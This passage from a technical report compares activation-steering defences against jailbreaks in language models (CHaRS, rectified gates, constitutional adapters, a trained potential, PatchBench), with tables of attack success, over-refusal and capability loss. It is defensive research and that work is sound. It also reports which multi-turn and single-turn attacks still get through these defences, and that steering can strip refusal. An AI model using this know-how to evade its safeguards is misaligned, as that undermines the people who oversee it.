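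Refused requests may not form one cloud. Requests about weapons and requests about fraud could lie in different regions, as could different families of jailbreak. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* introduced CHaRS, which allows for this by transporting clusters:

1. Divide the source and target activations into clusters and average each cluster.
2. Compute the squared distance from every source average to every target average.
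3. Find a plan that says how much of each source cluster goes to each target cluster, at low total cost. A smoothing term spreads the plan over several targets.
4. Give each source cluster i a displacement Dᵢ, from its own average to the weighted average of its targets.
5. At run time, mix the displacements, with more weight on clusters near the current activation: s(h) = Σ wᵢ(h) Dᵢ.

With one cluster on each side, CHaRS is the same as fixed steering. It assumes that the two clusters in each matched pair have equal covariances, so every displacement is a translation and no covariance matrix is needed. Giving each cluster its own variance per coordinate did not help, possibly because there were too few samples.

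Replacing Linear-AcT with CHaRS reduced toxic replies in all three models tested, from 1.93% to 1.23% on Llama 3 8B, from 1.80% to 1.03% on Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.67% to 0.53% on Gemma 2 2B. MMLU scores were lower by about one percentage point on Gemma and by less on the others. The paper's refusal experiments use transport to remove refusal, so they are not evidence that CHaRS works as a defence.

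The sizes below are for one layer with 4,096 numbers per activation, and leave out any gate.

| Map | Numbers to store | What it gives up | Behaviour tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gaussian map | 16,781,312 | Nothing, given enough data | Editing facts (SAKE) |
| One line per coordinate | 8,192 | Joint variation of coordinates | Toxicity; also truthfulness for Linear-AcT |
| Gaussian map in 16 directions | 65,808 | All change outside the subspace | Invented objects in captions (ResOT) |
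| 32 clusters on each side | 262,144 | Spread within clusters | Toxicity and removal of refusal (CHaRS) |

Of the transport methods in this section, only the trained potential of Chen and colleagues has results on causing refusal.

### How much clustering adds to one vector

On toxicity, the CHaRS paper compared its method with Linear-AcT but not with the plain difference of means. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, October 2026) made the missing comparison on Gemma 2 2B and Granite 3.1 2B. It covers only toxicity.

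Makarov proved that the displacements, averaged with the cluster sizes as weights, always equal the difference of means. For example, let three quarters of the source lie at 0 and one quarter at 4, and let three quarters of the target lie at 4 and one quarter at 12. The means are 1 and 6, so their difference is 5. Two different plans give:

| Plan | Displacement of the large cluster | Displacement of the small cluster | Weighted average |
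|---|---|---|---|
| Large to large, small to small | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Both spread over the whole target | 6 | 2 | 5 |

The plan affects a prompt only if the run-time weights wᵢ(h) differ from the cluster sizes. With the default settings in the CHaRS code, they hardly differ, because the four clusters are built from whole-text averages. These averages lie close together and far from any single token, so every token is about equally far from all four clusters. The average push was within 3% of the difference of means.

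Makarov then ran the original CHaRS code at every layer and compared it with Mean-AcT. In all eight tests, the two methods were statistically equivalent, to within 10% on toxicity and 2% on perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to another model. CHaRS also showed no advantage over Linear-AcT in these runs. This conflicts with the published result on Gemma. However, Makarov always took the model's most likely next word instead of sampling, and did not test the larger models on which CHaRS reported its biggest gains.

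A differently tuned map did beat the difference of means. It used 32 clusters of individual tokens, a transport plan that sent each cluster to a few nearby targets, and weights concentrated on the nearest clusters. At strength 3, toxicity was 37% to 39% lower than with the difference of means on Gemma and 51% to 61% lower on Granite, but at strength 1 the two methods did not differ significantly. The gain also appeared with other toxicity classifiers on Granite, but with only one of two on Gemma.

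Much of this gain could come from a better single vector rather than from pushing tokens differently. Makarov also used the same clusters to build a map that pushes nearly every token alike, and at strength 3 it left about 30% less toxicity than the difference of means. Strength 3 also raised perplexity on non-toxic prompts by 23% to 37% for every method, including the difference of means.

The amount of smoothing in the transport plan must also be chosen carefully. With the amount used in the CHaRS code, the tuned map reduced text to repeated fragments at strength 3. The toxicity classifier scored this broken text as less toxic, so selecting on that score alone could have favoured the broken map. A refusal test that counts any failure to help as a successful defence would also count broken text as a success.

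### Fitting on one precision and running on another

Many deployed models are quantized, meaning their weights are stored with fewer bits to save memory. Quantization changes the activations, so a map fitted on the original model might not suit the quantized one. Makarov tested an 8-bit format, INT8, and a 4-bit format, NF4.

At strength 3, the tuned map removed 88% to 92% of the quantized models' toxicity in both cases and still beat the difference of means. On NF4, a map fitted at full precision did not leave significantly more toxicity than one refitted on the quantized model. The confidence intervals for the extra toxicity reach at most 14% of what the difference of means leaves. For toxicity, a builder can therefore probably fit the map once at full precision and reuse it on the quantized model.

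A refusal map is more sensitive to a small shift in activations, because its gate must stay near zero on benign prompts. NF4 quantization shifted the average activations of Makarov's fitting texts by 7% to 11% of the activations' length. In AlphaSteer's models, the component of a benign activation that can affect the gate was only 8% to 20% of the activation's length. These figures come from different models, and most of the shift may fall in directions that don't affect such a gate. But if much of it falls in directions that do, quantization could cause over-refusal even while steering still works on jailbreaks. The gate should be retested on benign prompts in the quantized model, and refitted there if over-refusal has risen.

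## Training a small network to produce the push

Null-space regression and the Gaussian transport formula each produce a map in one calculation, but only for objectives with a closed-form solution. Gradient descent can fit a small network to any differentiable objective, including one that measures how the push changes the text the model writes. The result depends on the network's starting weights, the order of the training data and when training stops, so two runs on the same data can produce maps that behave differently.

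### A rectified gate

The smallest such network is a single rectified unit with an output vector:

s(h) = ReLU(w·h + b) v

ReLU(x) means max(0, x). The weights w, the constant b and the vector v are learned in training. For activations of 4,096 numbers, that makes 8,193 learned numbers per layer, the same as for a linear gate and its vector.

In the three-dimensional example used for AlphaSteer, the benign training activations have a third number of zero and the harmful activation is (1, 1, 2). With w = (0, 0, 1) and b = −0.3, the rectified gate compares with AlphaSteer's linear gate (fitted without a penalty) as follows:

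| Activation | w·h + b | Push, rectified gate | Push, linear gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, (1, 1, 2) | 1.7 | 1.7v | r |
| Any benign training activation | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| New benign, (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1r |
| New benign, (0.5, 0.5, −0.2) | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1r |

Because of the constant, the gate outputs zero for any third number up to 0.3, so small leftover values on unfamiliar benign prompts have no effect at any strength λ. The gate's output is never negative, so no input gets a backward push. However, a jailbreak whose third number is below 0.3 also gets no push, even if λ is raised, a weakness CAST shares.

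The flat part of the function also complicates training. When the gate is closed, small changes to w, b or v leave the output at zero, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent can't adjust them. As a result, a gate that is closed on every training example stays closed.

*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) introduced this form of gate to imitate a system prompt, the instructions an operator places before a conversation. The gate computes a separate strength for each token and is trained to bring the steered activations close to those the system prompt would have produced.

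### Training on documents about ethical conduct

*Constitutional adapters*, by Lowet and Kurzeja, uses the same gate with different training data. They started with the usual data, which were harmful requests the model had refused and jailbreaks that had worked, but the resulting vectors and adapters did poorly on unseen jailbreaks. They then removed all harmful requests from the training data.

In their place, Claude Opus 5 wrote roughly 18,000 documents based on the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. About 2,000 are conversations in which an assistant advises someone facing a dilemma. The rest are stories about AI characters who behave as the constitution describes. Training used the ordinary language-model objective of predicting each next token.

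Lowet and Kurzeja trained two kinds of object on these documents, mainly for Qwen3.5 4B:

- **Gates.** One rectified gate at each of the 32 layers, acting on every token, with 163,872 numbers in all.
- **Low-rank adapters.** A change to the model's own weights, which adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to the output matrix of attention in eight layers. This takes 212,992 numbers.

An adapter also produces a push that depends on the input. If z is the output of the attention heads, the changed matrix adds an extra BAz to the residual stream. But the adapter takes z as its input instead of h, so it is not a steering map s(h), and its results are weak evidence of how well gates work.

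To avoid closed gates, Lowet and Kurzeja started training with w = 0, b = 1 and v = 0, so that every gate is open and every push is zero. The gradients for w and b are proportional to v, so the first update changes only v, which amounts to fitting a fixed vector. The gate begins to vary once v is nonzero. They also penalized any layer's gate for staying closed throughout a document. In a refusal defence, this penalty should apply only to harmful training prompts, because on benign ones it would train the gate to open.

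The documents also teach tone and format, which have nothing to do with safety. To cancel these, Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second copy of each object on documents of similar form, based on a handbook of careful work with no ethical content. They then subtracted its push:

h → h + λ[s_C(h) − s_N(h)]

Here s_C comes from the constitutional documents and s_N from the neutral ones. Their difference can push backwards along the neutral gate's vector, which a single gate cannot do. A benign prompt gets no push only if both gates are closed or their pushes cancel, and the training objective rewards neither.

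Applied alone, the neutral gates weakened the model's defences, and they did so again when Lowet and Kurzeja set λ = −1. This suggests that subtraction does not work simply by reversing a harmful change. It supports their explanation that the two sets of gates share an unwanted component, which subtraction removes.

The trained vectors were nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction r at the layer where the researchers compared them. The gates therefore change behaviour in some way other than pushing directly along r.

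### Multi-turn gains and their cost

The clearest gains were against multi-turn jailbreaks, in which an attacker leads up to a harmful request over a conversation. Lowet and Kurzeja used two of these, Crescendo and ActorAttack. They also measured coding with BigCodeBench and tool use with BFCL, which checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. The figures below for gates and adapters are averages over three training runs, after subtraction.

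| | No steering | Fixed refusal vector | Gates | Adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 99% | 91% | 84% | 75% |
| ActorAttack attacks that succeeded | 95% | 88% | 51% | 59% |
| Refusals on XSTest | 5% | 15% | 26% | 24% |
| BigCodeBench tasks solved | 46% | 44% | 38% | 25% |
| BFCL calls correct | 78% | 77% | 65% | 64% |

The gates reduced multi-turn attack success by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with 8 for the fixed vector, but Crescendo still succeeded in most attempts. On four single-turn jailbreaks, the gates and the fixed vector performed about equally well, reducing success by an average of 23 and 24 points.

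All three methods raised over-refusal by 10 to 18 points overall, but on XSTest the gates raised it by 21 points and the fixed vector by 10. Over-refusal could rise less on OR-Bench Hard because the unsteered model already refused 76% of its harmless prompts.

The three gate runs also differed widely:

| | Weakest defence | Strongest defence |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo attacks that succeeded | 96% | 71% |
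| ActorAttack attacks that succeeded | 67% | 42% |
| Refusals on XSTest | 16% | 37% |
| Refusals on OR-Bench Hard | 68% | 95% |

The runs used the same documents and differed only in the order of the data and the held-out sample. The run that blocked the most attacks also refused the most harmless prompts, much as if the steering strength λ had been raised. A comparison at one strength therefore can't distinguish a better map from a stronger push, so Lowet and Kurzeja varied the strength. For multi-turn attacks, the adapters gave a better trade-off than the fixed vector at every strength tested. The gates gave a better multi-turn defence only at λ = 1 and above, where over-refusal was also higher.

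The losses in coding and tool use are large for a method meant to leave ordinary work alone. The gates lost 8 points on BigCodeBench and 13 on BFCL, the adapters lost 21 and 14, and the fixed vector lost 2 and 1. Subtraction reduced the gates' loss on BFCL, which was 29 points without it. The gates act on every token, but the training documents are mostly prose, so the gates may open in program code, where training gave them little guidance. Adding a penalty on the push for ordinary code and tool calls would test this directly.

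Over-refusal may explain part of the coding loss. The chat version of Qwen often refused BigCodeBench tasks when it used adapters trained directly on it. It complied more often with the adapters in the table, which were trained on the base version, before chat training, and then moved to the chat version unchanged.

Results on three other models, with one training run each, were generally similar but smaller and less consistent. On Llama 3.1 8B, the subtracted gates produced broken text in tests where the model acted as an agent with tools.

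### A potential that rises towards refusal

Chen and colleagues train a larger network, f, called the potential, which maps each activation to a single number. The push follows the gradient ∇f, the direction in which f rises fastest, so training should make f higher on refused requests than elsewhere.

The objective comes from a version of optimal transport that uses plain distance as its cost instead of squared distance. The least average distance needed to turn one distribution into another is the Wasserstein-1 distance, W₁. It has a second, equivalent definition, called the dual:

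W₁ = the largest possible value of (mean of f on the target − mean of f on the source)

where f can be any function that satisfies

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ‖x − y‖ for every pair of points

A function that meets this condition is 1-Lipschitz, which means its values at any two points differ by at most the distance between those points. Wherever its gradient exists, the gradient's length is at most 1.

A transport plan pairs source points with target points, and f rises by at most the distance between the two points in each pair. The average rise therefore can't exceed the average distance under any plan, which proves half of the equality. By the duality theorem, the largest possible average rise equals the smallest possible average distance. For example, if every source point is at 0 and every target point is at 4, then f(x) = x rises by 4 and every plan moves points by 4.

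A plan covers only the training activations, so it gives no destination for a new prompt. The dual is useful because a trained f has a gradient at nearly every activation, including new ones.

However, the gradient of this potential gives only a direction. Along the paths of an optimal plan it has length 1, whether the target is near or far. With squared distance, the potential would determine the length of the move too. Chen and colleagues instead set the distance by hand, through a number of steps K and a step size η:

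h_(k+1) = h_k + η ∇f(h_k), for k = 0 to K − 1

The direction can change from step to step as the activation moves. If the gradient's length never exceeds 1, each step is at most η long, so the total push satisfies

‖h_K − h_0‖ ≤ η(‖∇f(h_0)‖ + … + ‖∇f(h_(K−1))‖) ≤ Kη

Chen and colleagues use 20 steps on all three of their models:

| Model | Step size η | Cap on the total push |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.05 | 1 |
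| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.2 | 4 |

A rectified gate has no such cap, because its push keeps growing with w·h.

The network f has layers of width d, d/2, d/4 and 1, where d is the length of the activation. If the first width is the input, f has about 10.5 million parameters for Llama. All its hidden units are ReLUs, so f is piecewise linear and its gradient is constant on each piece. The resulting steering map therefore assigns the same vector to every activation within a piece, and some of these vectors can be zero.

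### Three training aims

The training loss combines three aims:

1. **Raise f on refused requests.** The loss is the mean of f on all other activations minus its mean on refused ones. A penalty with weight 100 applies wherever the gradient's length exceeds 1, at random points on lines between the two groups.
2. **Keep f flat on benign prompts.** The loss is the mean of ‖∇f(h)‖² over benign activations, again with weight 100.
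3. **Make f steep on jailbreaks.** The loss is minus the mean of ‖∇f(h)‖² over simulated jailbreak activations, with weight 1.

The first aim includes benign activations among the "others", so by itself it would push benign prompts towards refusal. The second aim counteracts this by flattening f around the benign training activations. But f still has to rise somewhere between benign prompts and refused ones, and a new benign prompt that falls on that slope is pushed towards refusal. Borderline prompts are the most likely to fall there.

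The third aim rewards only the length of the gradient, so a long push in a useless direction would satisfy it equally well. The first aim therefore has to supply the direction.

The third aim also conflicts with the limit on the gradient's length. Suppose the penalty and the third aim act on the same point, and the gradient there has length g, with g above 1. Together they contribute

100(g − 1) − g²

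This expression increases from g = 1 to g = 50, so gradient descent starting from a small g should stop near 1. Above g = 50 the expression decreases, and beyond g = 99 it is lower than at g = 1. Training therefore favors the limit but doesn't guarantee it, and the caps in the table are approximate. A builder can enforce a strict cap when the model runs by dividing any gradient longer than 1 by its length.

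### Alternating with simulated failures

The third aim needs jailbreak activations, but Chen and colleagues train without any jailbreak prompts. Their training set has 500 ordinary instructions, 500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that sound harmful, and 1,000 plainly harmful requests. They simulate the missing activations by shifting those of harmful requests that the model refuses, and alternate between two steps:

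1. Hold f fixed and search for simulated jailbreak activations on which its gradient is short. These are the cases the current map would fail to correct.
2. Hold those activations fixed and update f on all three aims.

Each round trains the map on the failures of its previous version. If it were trained on a fixed collection of jailbreaks instead, the map could stop improving once it handled them.

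Chen and colleagues used real jailbreaks only as a check. For each of six attack families, they found the ten main directions of the real activations and measured what share of the squared length of the 20 best-matching simulated activations lay along those directions. On Llama, this share rose during training for every family, and the harm score fell. Without the search for hard cases, the share stayed low and the harm score levelled off at a worse value. A search aimed at one fixed opening phrase of a harmful reply also covered fewer families.

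The measure covers only the best matches, so it doesn't show that the simulation reproduces everything a real attack can do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some jailbreaks may lie in regions their simulation hardly reaches.

### Results on six attack families

The tests covered the same six attack families, from GCG to FewShot, as the test of AlphaSteer on unseen attacks. The harm column below gives the average StrongReject score across the six. Over-refusal is the share of harmless OR-Bench prompts that the model refused. Circuit breakers, included for comparison, retrain a model so that its activations become meaningless when it starts a harmful answer.

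| Model and defence | Harm | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, none | 14.9 | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 3.9 | 49.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaSteer | 5.4 | 24.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, potential | 4.0 | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B, none | 59.7 | 1.7% |
| Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | 5.4 | 83.3% |
| Mistral 7B, AlphaSteer | 5.9 | 25.6% |
| Mistral 7B, potential | 5.3 | 20.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 33.3 | 4.6% |
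| Qwen2.5 7B, circuit breakers | 5.7 | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaSteer | 4.5 | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, potential | 4.5 | 23.3% |

The potential matched or slightly beat AlphaSteer on harm, even though AlphaSteer was trained on attacks from all six families and the potential was trained on none of them. This is the strongest evidence for the method. On Mistral, the potential averaged 4.9 on harm across the five families other than GCG, compared with 32.3 for AlphaSteer when it was trained only on GCG.

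No attack family scored above 7.1% against the potential on any model. The abstract describes attack success as mostly below 5%, which is true of ten of the 18 scores but only two of the six on Mistral.

Training for the second aim did not bring the push on borderline prompts to zero. Over-refusal more than doubled on Llama and rose about fivefold on Qwen and twelvefold on Mistral. These figures may understate the problem, since 500 of the training prompts also came from OR-Bench. Testing on another set, such as XSTest, would show how much of the advantage over AlphaSteer depends on that shared source.

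Capability scores changed less. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where Qwen's score fell from 89.9% to 85.9%. Scores on ARC-C, a set of school science questions, fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

The number of steps controls the steering strength. Chen and colleagues tried 2 to 64 steps and found that more steps reduced harm but increased over-refusal on all three models. The gains against jailbreaks became small after roughly 16 to 32 steps. With the 20 steps they chose, steering one prompt takes 0.08 seconds and steering a batch of 100 takes 1.23 seconds.

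### Linear maps against the network

Chen and colleagues compared three versions on Mistral to find out how much the network contributes. The harm score here is an average over five families, excluding FewShot, and is 63.5 with no defence.

| Map | Steps | Harm | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, as in AlphaSteer | 1 | 5.9 | 23.8% |
| Linear | 20 | 5.2 | 22.5% |
| Network | 20 | 4.9 | 20.7% |

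The one-step linear map achieves nearly all of the reduction in harm. Repeating the step lowers the harm score by another 0.7 points, and the network lowers it by 0.3 more. The network helps more with over-refusal, which it cuts by 1.7 percentage points. The comparison uses one model and no repeated runs, so differences this small could be due to chance.

The comparison also has a mathematical problem. Chen and colleagues derive the linear map Φh as the gradient of a quadratic potential, f(h) = ½hᵀΦh, but the gradient equals Φh only if Φ is symmetric. AlphaSteer's matrix, rwᵀ, is symmetric only when w is parallel to r, so in general its map is not the gradient of any quadratic potential.

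In the three-dimensional example, the benign activations span the first two axes, and r lies along the first. If a symmetric matrix gives zero for every benign activation, its first two columns are zero, and by symmetry so are its first two rows. It can then push only along the third axis, not along r. AlphaSteer avoids this limit by detecting harm along one direction and pushing along another.

The 20-step linear map therefore either has a restriction that AlphaSteer doesn't, or isn't the gradient of a potential. If it has the restriction, the comparison overstates the network's value.

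The same restriction applies in a weaker form to any potential. A push g(h)r with a fixed direction is a gradient only if g depends on h solely through r·h, which rules out most of the gates in this report. A network can get round this when the two groups are well separated. For example, let

f(h) = φ(third number) × (first number)

where φ is a smooth function that equals 0 near the benign activations and 1 near the harmful ones. The gradient is then zero near the benign group and exactly r near the harmful group. In between, where φ is rising, the gradient gains an extra component along the third axis. Borderline prompts may thus get pushes in directions unrelated to refusal, which a rectified gate with v = r would avoid.

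### Predicting a vector from the prompt

Another way to train a network is to give it a target vector for every prompt. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Steer*, did this for the image-and-text model LLaVA-1.5. Their method has four steps:

1. For each training prompt, append a completion that shows the wanted behaviour and another that shows the unwanted one.
2. Run the model on both and subtract the activations at the last token. The difference is the target vector for that prompt.
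3. Train a network with one hidden layer of 100 units to predict the target from the activation at the end of the original prompt, by minimising the squared error.
4. At run time, predict one vector from the prompt and add it, scaled by λ, to every generated token.

The appended completions varied with the subject. For questions about illegal or harmful activities, the desired completion treated the request as harmful. For legal, financial and health questions, it referred the user to a human expert.

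The prompts came from MM-SafetyBench, which pairs an ordinary-looking question with an image that names the activity the question is about. Parekh and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the 1,531 prompts and tested it on the rest. They compared it with two fixed vectors, one averaged over all the targets and one built only from completions about harmful activities. They used a safety classifier to identify unsafe replies and another model to grade reply quality from 0 to 9.

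| Steering | Unsafe replies | Referrals to an expert | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 25.0% | 6.92 |
| Random vector of similar length | 18.3% | 22.4% | 6.36 |
| Fixed, all targets | 16.1% | 32.9% | 6.61 |
| Fixed, harmful activities only | 8.9% | 27.6% | 6.42 |
| Network | 8.2% | 39.5% | 6.56 |

The network beat the better fixed vector by 0.7 percentage points on unsafe replies, or about two replies, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer a predicted vector for plain refusal. The network improved more clearly on referrals, which applied only to the legal, financial and health questions. One fixed vector can't make the model both refuse a hacking request and refer a pension question to an adviser.

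Steering with the random vector reduces unsafe replies nearly half as much as steering with the network. Some of the apparent safety may therefore come from disturbing the model, which also lowers the quality of its text. In one failure that Parekh and colleagues show, the steered reply was harmless but unrelated to the image.

The main results do not include an over-refusal rate on ordinary requests. The training data also had no examples where the right push was zero, so the network was not trained to leave ordinary prompts alone. A builder could add benign prompts with a target of zero and use r as the target for harmful ones. When harmful and benign prompts have the same activation, a network that minimises squared error predicts the average of their targets. If three in ten training prompts at some activation were harmful, the ideal prediction would be 0.3r, and a threshold could then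 remove such weak pushes.

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) generates a steering vector from a written instruction, such as a request to answer in C++. The generating network is a shortened copy of the steered model, so it is not small. Its input is the instruction and, optionally, the steered model's activations on the user's prompt. For instructions absent from training, adding those activations raised the score on Gemma 2 2B from 0.37 to 0.61 out of 2. Putting the instruction in the prompt instead scored 0.76.

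The main experiments cover about 16,000 instructions on general concepts and do not test refusal. Like the results on truthfulness, they support varying the steering direction mainly on tasks other than refusal.

### Keeping nonlinear maps stable

Nonlinear functions can also turn moderate changes in an activation into very large ones. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) compared several nonlinear functions inside random, untrained steering maps. Cube and cubic functions often made the text repeat itself, while functions with bounded slopes kept it stable. Rectified units have bounded slopes, but large trained weights can still make the slope of the whole network steep.

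Gates at several layers can also amplify one another. Suppose every layer has the same gate, and the model's own layers leave its reading x = w·h + b unchanged. An open gate adds λxv to the activation, so the next gate reads

x(1 + λ w·v)

If w·v = 0.1 and λ = 1, the reading grows by 10% per layer and is 21 times as large after 32 layers. At λ = 1.25, it is 43 times as large. Real gates differ from layer to layer, and training at λ = 1 would normally correct such growth at that strength. But that training doesn't prepare the map for higher strengths, so a small increase in λ can have an unexpectedly large effect.

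Capping each gate at 1, with min(1, ReLU(w·h + b)), stops this growth and limits the push to λ‖v‖ per layer. Predicting one vector from the unsteered prompt, as Parekh and colleagues do, avoids the feedback altogether. But unlike a gate that acts on every token, that network can't adjust the push if the reply later turns harmful.

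## Measuring refusal gains and benign damage against a fixed vector

A steering map is worth the extra fitting only if the model refuses fewer benign prompts than it would under a fixed vector that stops as many attacks. Few published comparisons test this directly. Most run each method at only one strength, and the one chosen for the fixed vector often makes the model refuse almost everything.

The choice of steering strength can determine how much better a map looks than a fixed vector. Suppose that at λ = 1 a fixed vector makes a model refuse 96% of attacks and 40% of benign prompts, while a map makes it refuse 86% and 10%. The gap in over-refusal is 30 points. If the fixed vector at λ = 0.6 gives 86% and 16%, the gap is only 6 points when both methods refuse the same share of attacks. The other 24 points came from setting the vector's strength too high.

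### A fair test

1. Divide the prompts into training, validation and test sets. Keep each harmful request and all its variants in one set, and keep at least one attack family for the test set alone.
2. Tune every method on the same validation prompts, with the same score and a similar number of trials. For the fixed vector, tune the layer and token position as well as λ.
3. Run each method at a range of strengths, from no visible effect up to the point where the text breaks down.
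4. Plot refusals of attacks against refusals of benign prompts, and compare the methods where they stop equally many attacks.
5. Measure over-refusal both on ordinary requests and on harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones.
6. Measure general ability with tasks that need a long written answer, such as mathematics and code, as well as with multiple-choice questions.

The second step is easy to neglect, because a fixed vector is usually the baseline rather than the paper's own method. In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja took more care than most. For Qwen3.5 4B they computed 288 candidate vectors, one for each combination of 32 layers and 9 template tokens. They rejected candidates that changed replies to harmless prompts too much, that failed to cause refusals when added, or that came from the last fifth of the layers. Of the 23 left, they kept the one whose removal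 most reduced refusals of harmful prompts. They then tried strengths of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5 and chose 0.3, which raised refusals on XSTest by about 10 points.

At that setting, the vector lowered scores by 0.5 points on MMLU and 0.1 on GSM8K, both well within sampling error. It cut the success rate of PAIR attacks from 44% to 4%. Against an attack that tries 75 randomly garbled versions of each request, it cut the success rate from 76% to 24%. It did little against multi-turn jailbreaks. A map has to beat these figures, which are much better than those of the fixed vectors in most comparisons.

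The sixth step matters because multiple-choice tests can miss damage. Lowet and Kurzeja scored MMLU by checking which of the four answer letters had the highest probability, so a model that would refuse to answer in writing could still get full marks. Long answers also give steering more chances to cause an error. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models write out their answers to both kinds of test. Their defence lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score by 3.8 points on GSM8K but only 0.1 on MMLU.

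TERM multiplies one layer's own update by a number between −1 and 1, which falls when the model's attention over recent tokens stays more spread out than it was over the prompt. It uses no refusal direction and is not a steering map, but its experiments include a check that would suit any steering method. Dang and colleagues compared the outcome for each prompt with and without the defence. On Qwen3 14B, the defence stopped 103 of 650 attacks that had previously worked, and let through 56 that had previously failed. On 550 benign prompts, it removed 9 refusals and caused 33 new ones. An average would show only the net change. A linear gate could also improve some outcomes and worsen others, because it pushes some prompts away from refusal.

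### How PatchBench works

Canesse and colleagues published PatchBench in October 2026 to test steps 5 and 6. It starts from failures that a particular model actually produced. A classifier called WildGuard picked out the harmful answers, then a language model compared them in pairs and ranked them by harmfulness, using the Elo system from chess. The researchers then read the top 200 for each of eight models and kept 50 per model. They tested steering on four of those models, one from each developer.

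For each of the 50 failures, the language model Mistral Large wrote 29 neighbouring prompts:

- **19 harmful neighbours:** ten paraphrases, two translations, three changes of punctuation, three versions with spelling or grammar mistakes, and one with upper and lower case swapped.
- **5 benign neighbours with the same structure:** the form of the request stays, including any list of answer choices, but the purpose is harmless.
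- **5 benign neighbours with the same words:** the main harmful terms appear in a harmless question.

PatchBench gives two scores. Harmful correction is the share of the original prompt and its 19 harmful neighbours that the model refuses. Benign preservation is the share of the ten benign neighbours that the model does not refuse, so over-refusal is 100% minus this score.

WildGuard also classifies each reply as a refusal or not. On 202 replies that three people had labelled, it agreed with the majority 92.6% of the time. It missed 11 refusals and wrongly labelled 4 other replies as refusals, so it slightly understates correction and overstates preservation. The larger weakness is that preservation counts any reply that isn't a refusal, including a wrong or garbled one.

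### Results on four models

Canesse and colleagues computed the fixed vector from 100 ordinary Alpaca prompts. They followed the prompts with endings that either refused or complied, and took the main direction in which the activations for the two kinds of ending differed. They added this vector at every layer in the middle half of the model. CAST used the same vector at the same strength, but only when its detector triggered. AdaSteer and AlphaSteer instead used r, computed from harmful prompts.

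Each cell below gives harmful correction, then benign preservation, in per cent.

| Model | No steering | Fixed vector | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
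| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| Average | 30.4 / 98.4 | 90.3 / 51.6 | 72.5 / 80.4 | 85.3 / 83.1 | 79.8 / 89.7 |

On average, AlphaSteer preserved 38 points more than the fixed vector but corrected 10 points less, so the averages are not a comparison at equal defence. The results for some individual models come close to one. On Llama, the fixed vector, AdaSteer and AlphaSteer all corrected about 88% of harmful prompts, and the model refused 52%, 35% and 26% of benign neighbours respectively. On Gemma, AdaSteer matched the fixed vector's correction with 13% over-refusal instead of 72%. On Qwen, AlphaSteer corrected 3 points less than the fixed vector and cut over-refusal from 33% to 6%.

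These near-matches are the study's best evidence that maps help. On Mistral, both maps corrected 13 to 17 points less than the fixed vector, so a weaker fixed vector might close part of that gap.

Even at equal correction, the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because AlphaSteer and AdaSteer used a different vector from the fixed baseline. They also trained on harmful prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, though not on the test prompts themselves, whereas the fixed vector was built without any harmful prompts.

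Comparing CAST with the fixed vector is cleaner, because they differ mainly in CAST's detector. CAST removed about half of the over-refusal on Qwen and Llama, about two thirds on Gemma and nearly four fifths on Mistral. But harmful correction fell by 7 to 29 points, because the detector also missed harmful prompts.

The two kinds of benign neighbour help to identify what a gate has mistaken for harm. On Llama, AlphaSteer caused few refusals of prompts that reused harmful words but many of prompts that shared the structure of harmful requests, so it had apparently learned something about the form of those requests. The obvious remedy would be to add more benign training prompts in those forms, such as harmless questions with a list of choices. On the same model, AdaSteer also reacted substantially to the words.

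Small differences in the table mean little. Each preservation score is based on 500 prompts. A score near 90% would have a standard error of 1.3 points if all the prompts behaved independently, and 4.2 points if the ten neighbours of each failure always behaved alike. When Canesse and colleagues had GPT-4o write a second set of neighbours, some scores for single models changed by about 10 points. The averages changed less and the methods' ranking did not change, although CAST's preservation fell from about 80% to 74%.

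### What MMLU adds

The same steered models were tested on MMLU with five worked examples in each prompt. The table gives the change in MMLU score from the unsteered model, in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | −20.8 | −21.6 | −6.2 | −17.2 |
| CAST | −3.4 | −1.2 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| AdaSteer | −2.5 | −11.9 | −5.8 | −4.0 |
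| AlphaSteer | −4.9 | −10.3 | −2.5 | −10.2 |

AlphaSteer lost 2.5 to 10.3 points, while the fixed vector lost 6.2 to 21.6. CAST lost the least on three of the four models. With CAST, Llama's MMLU score hardly changed, but the model refused 29% of the benign neighbours.

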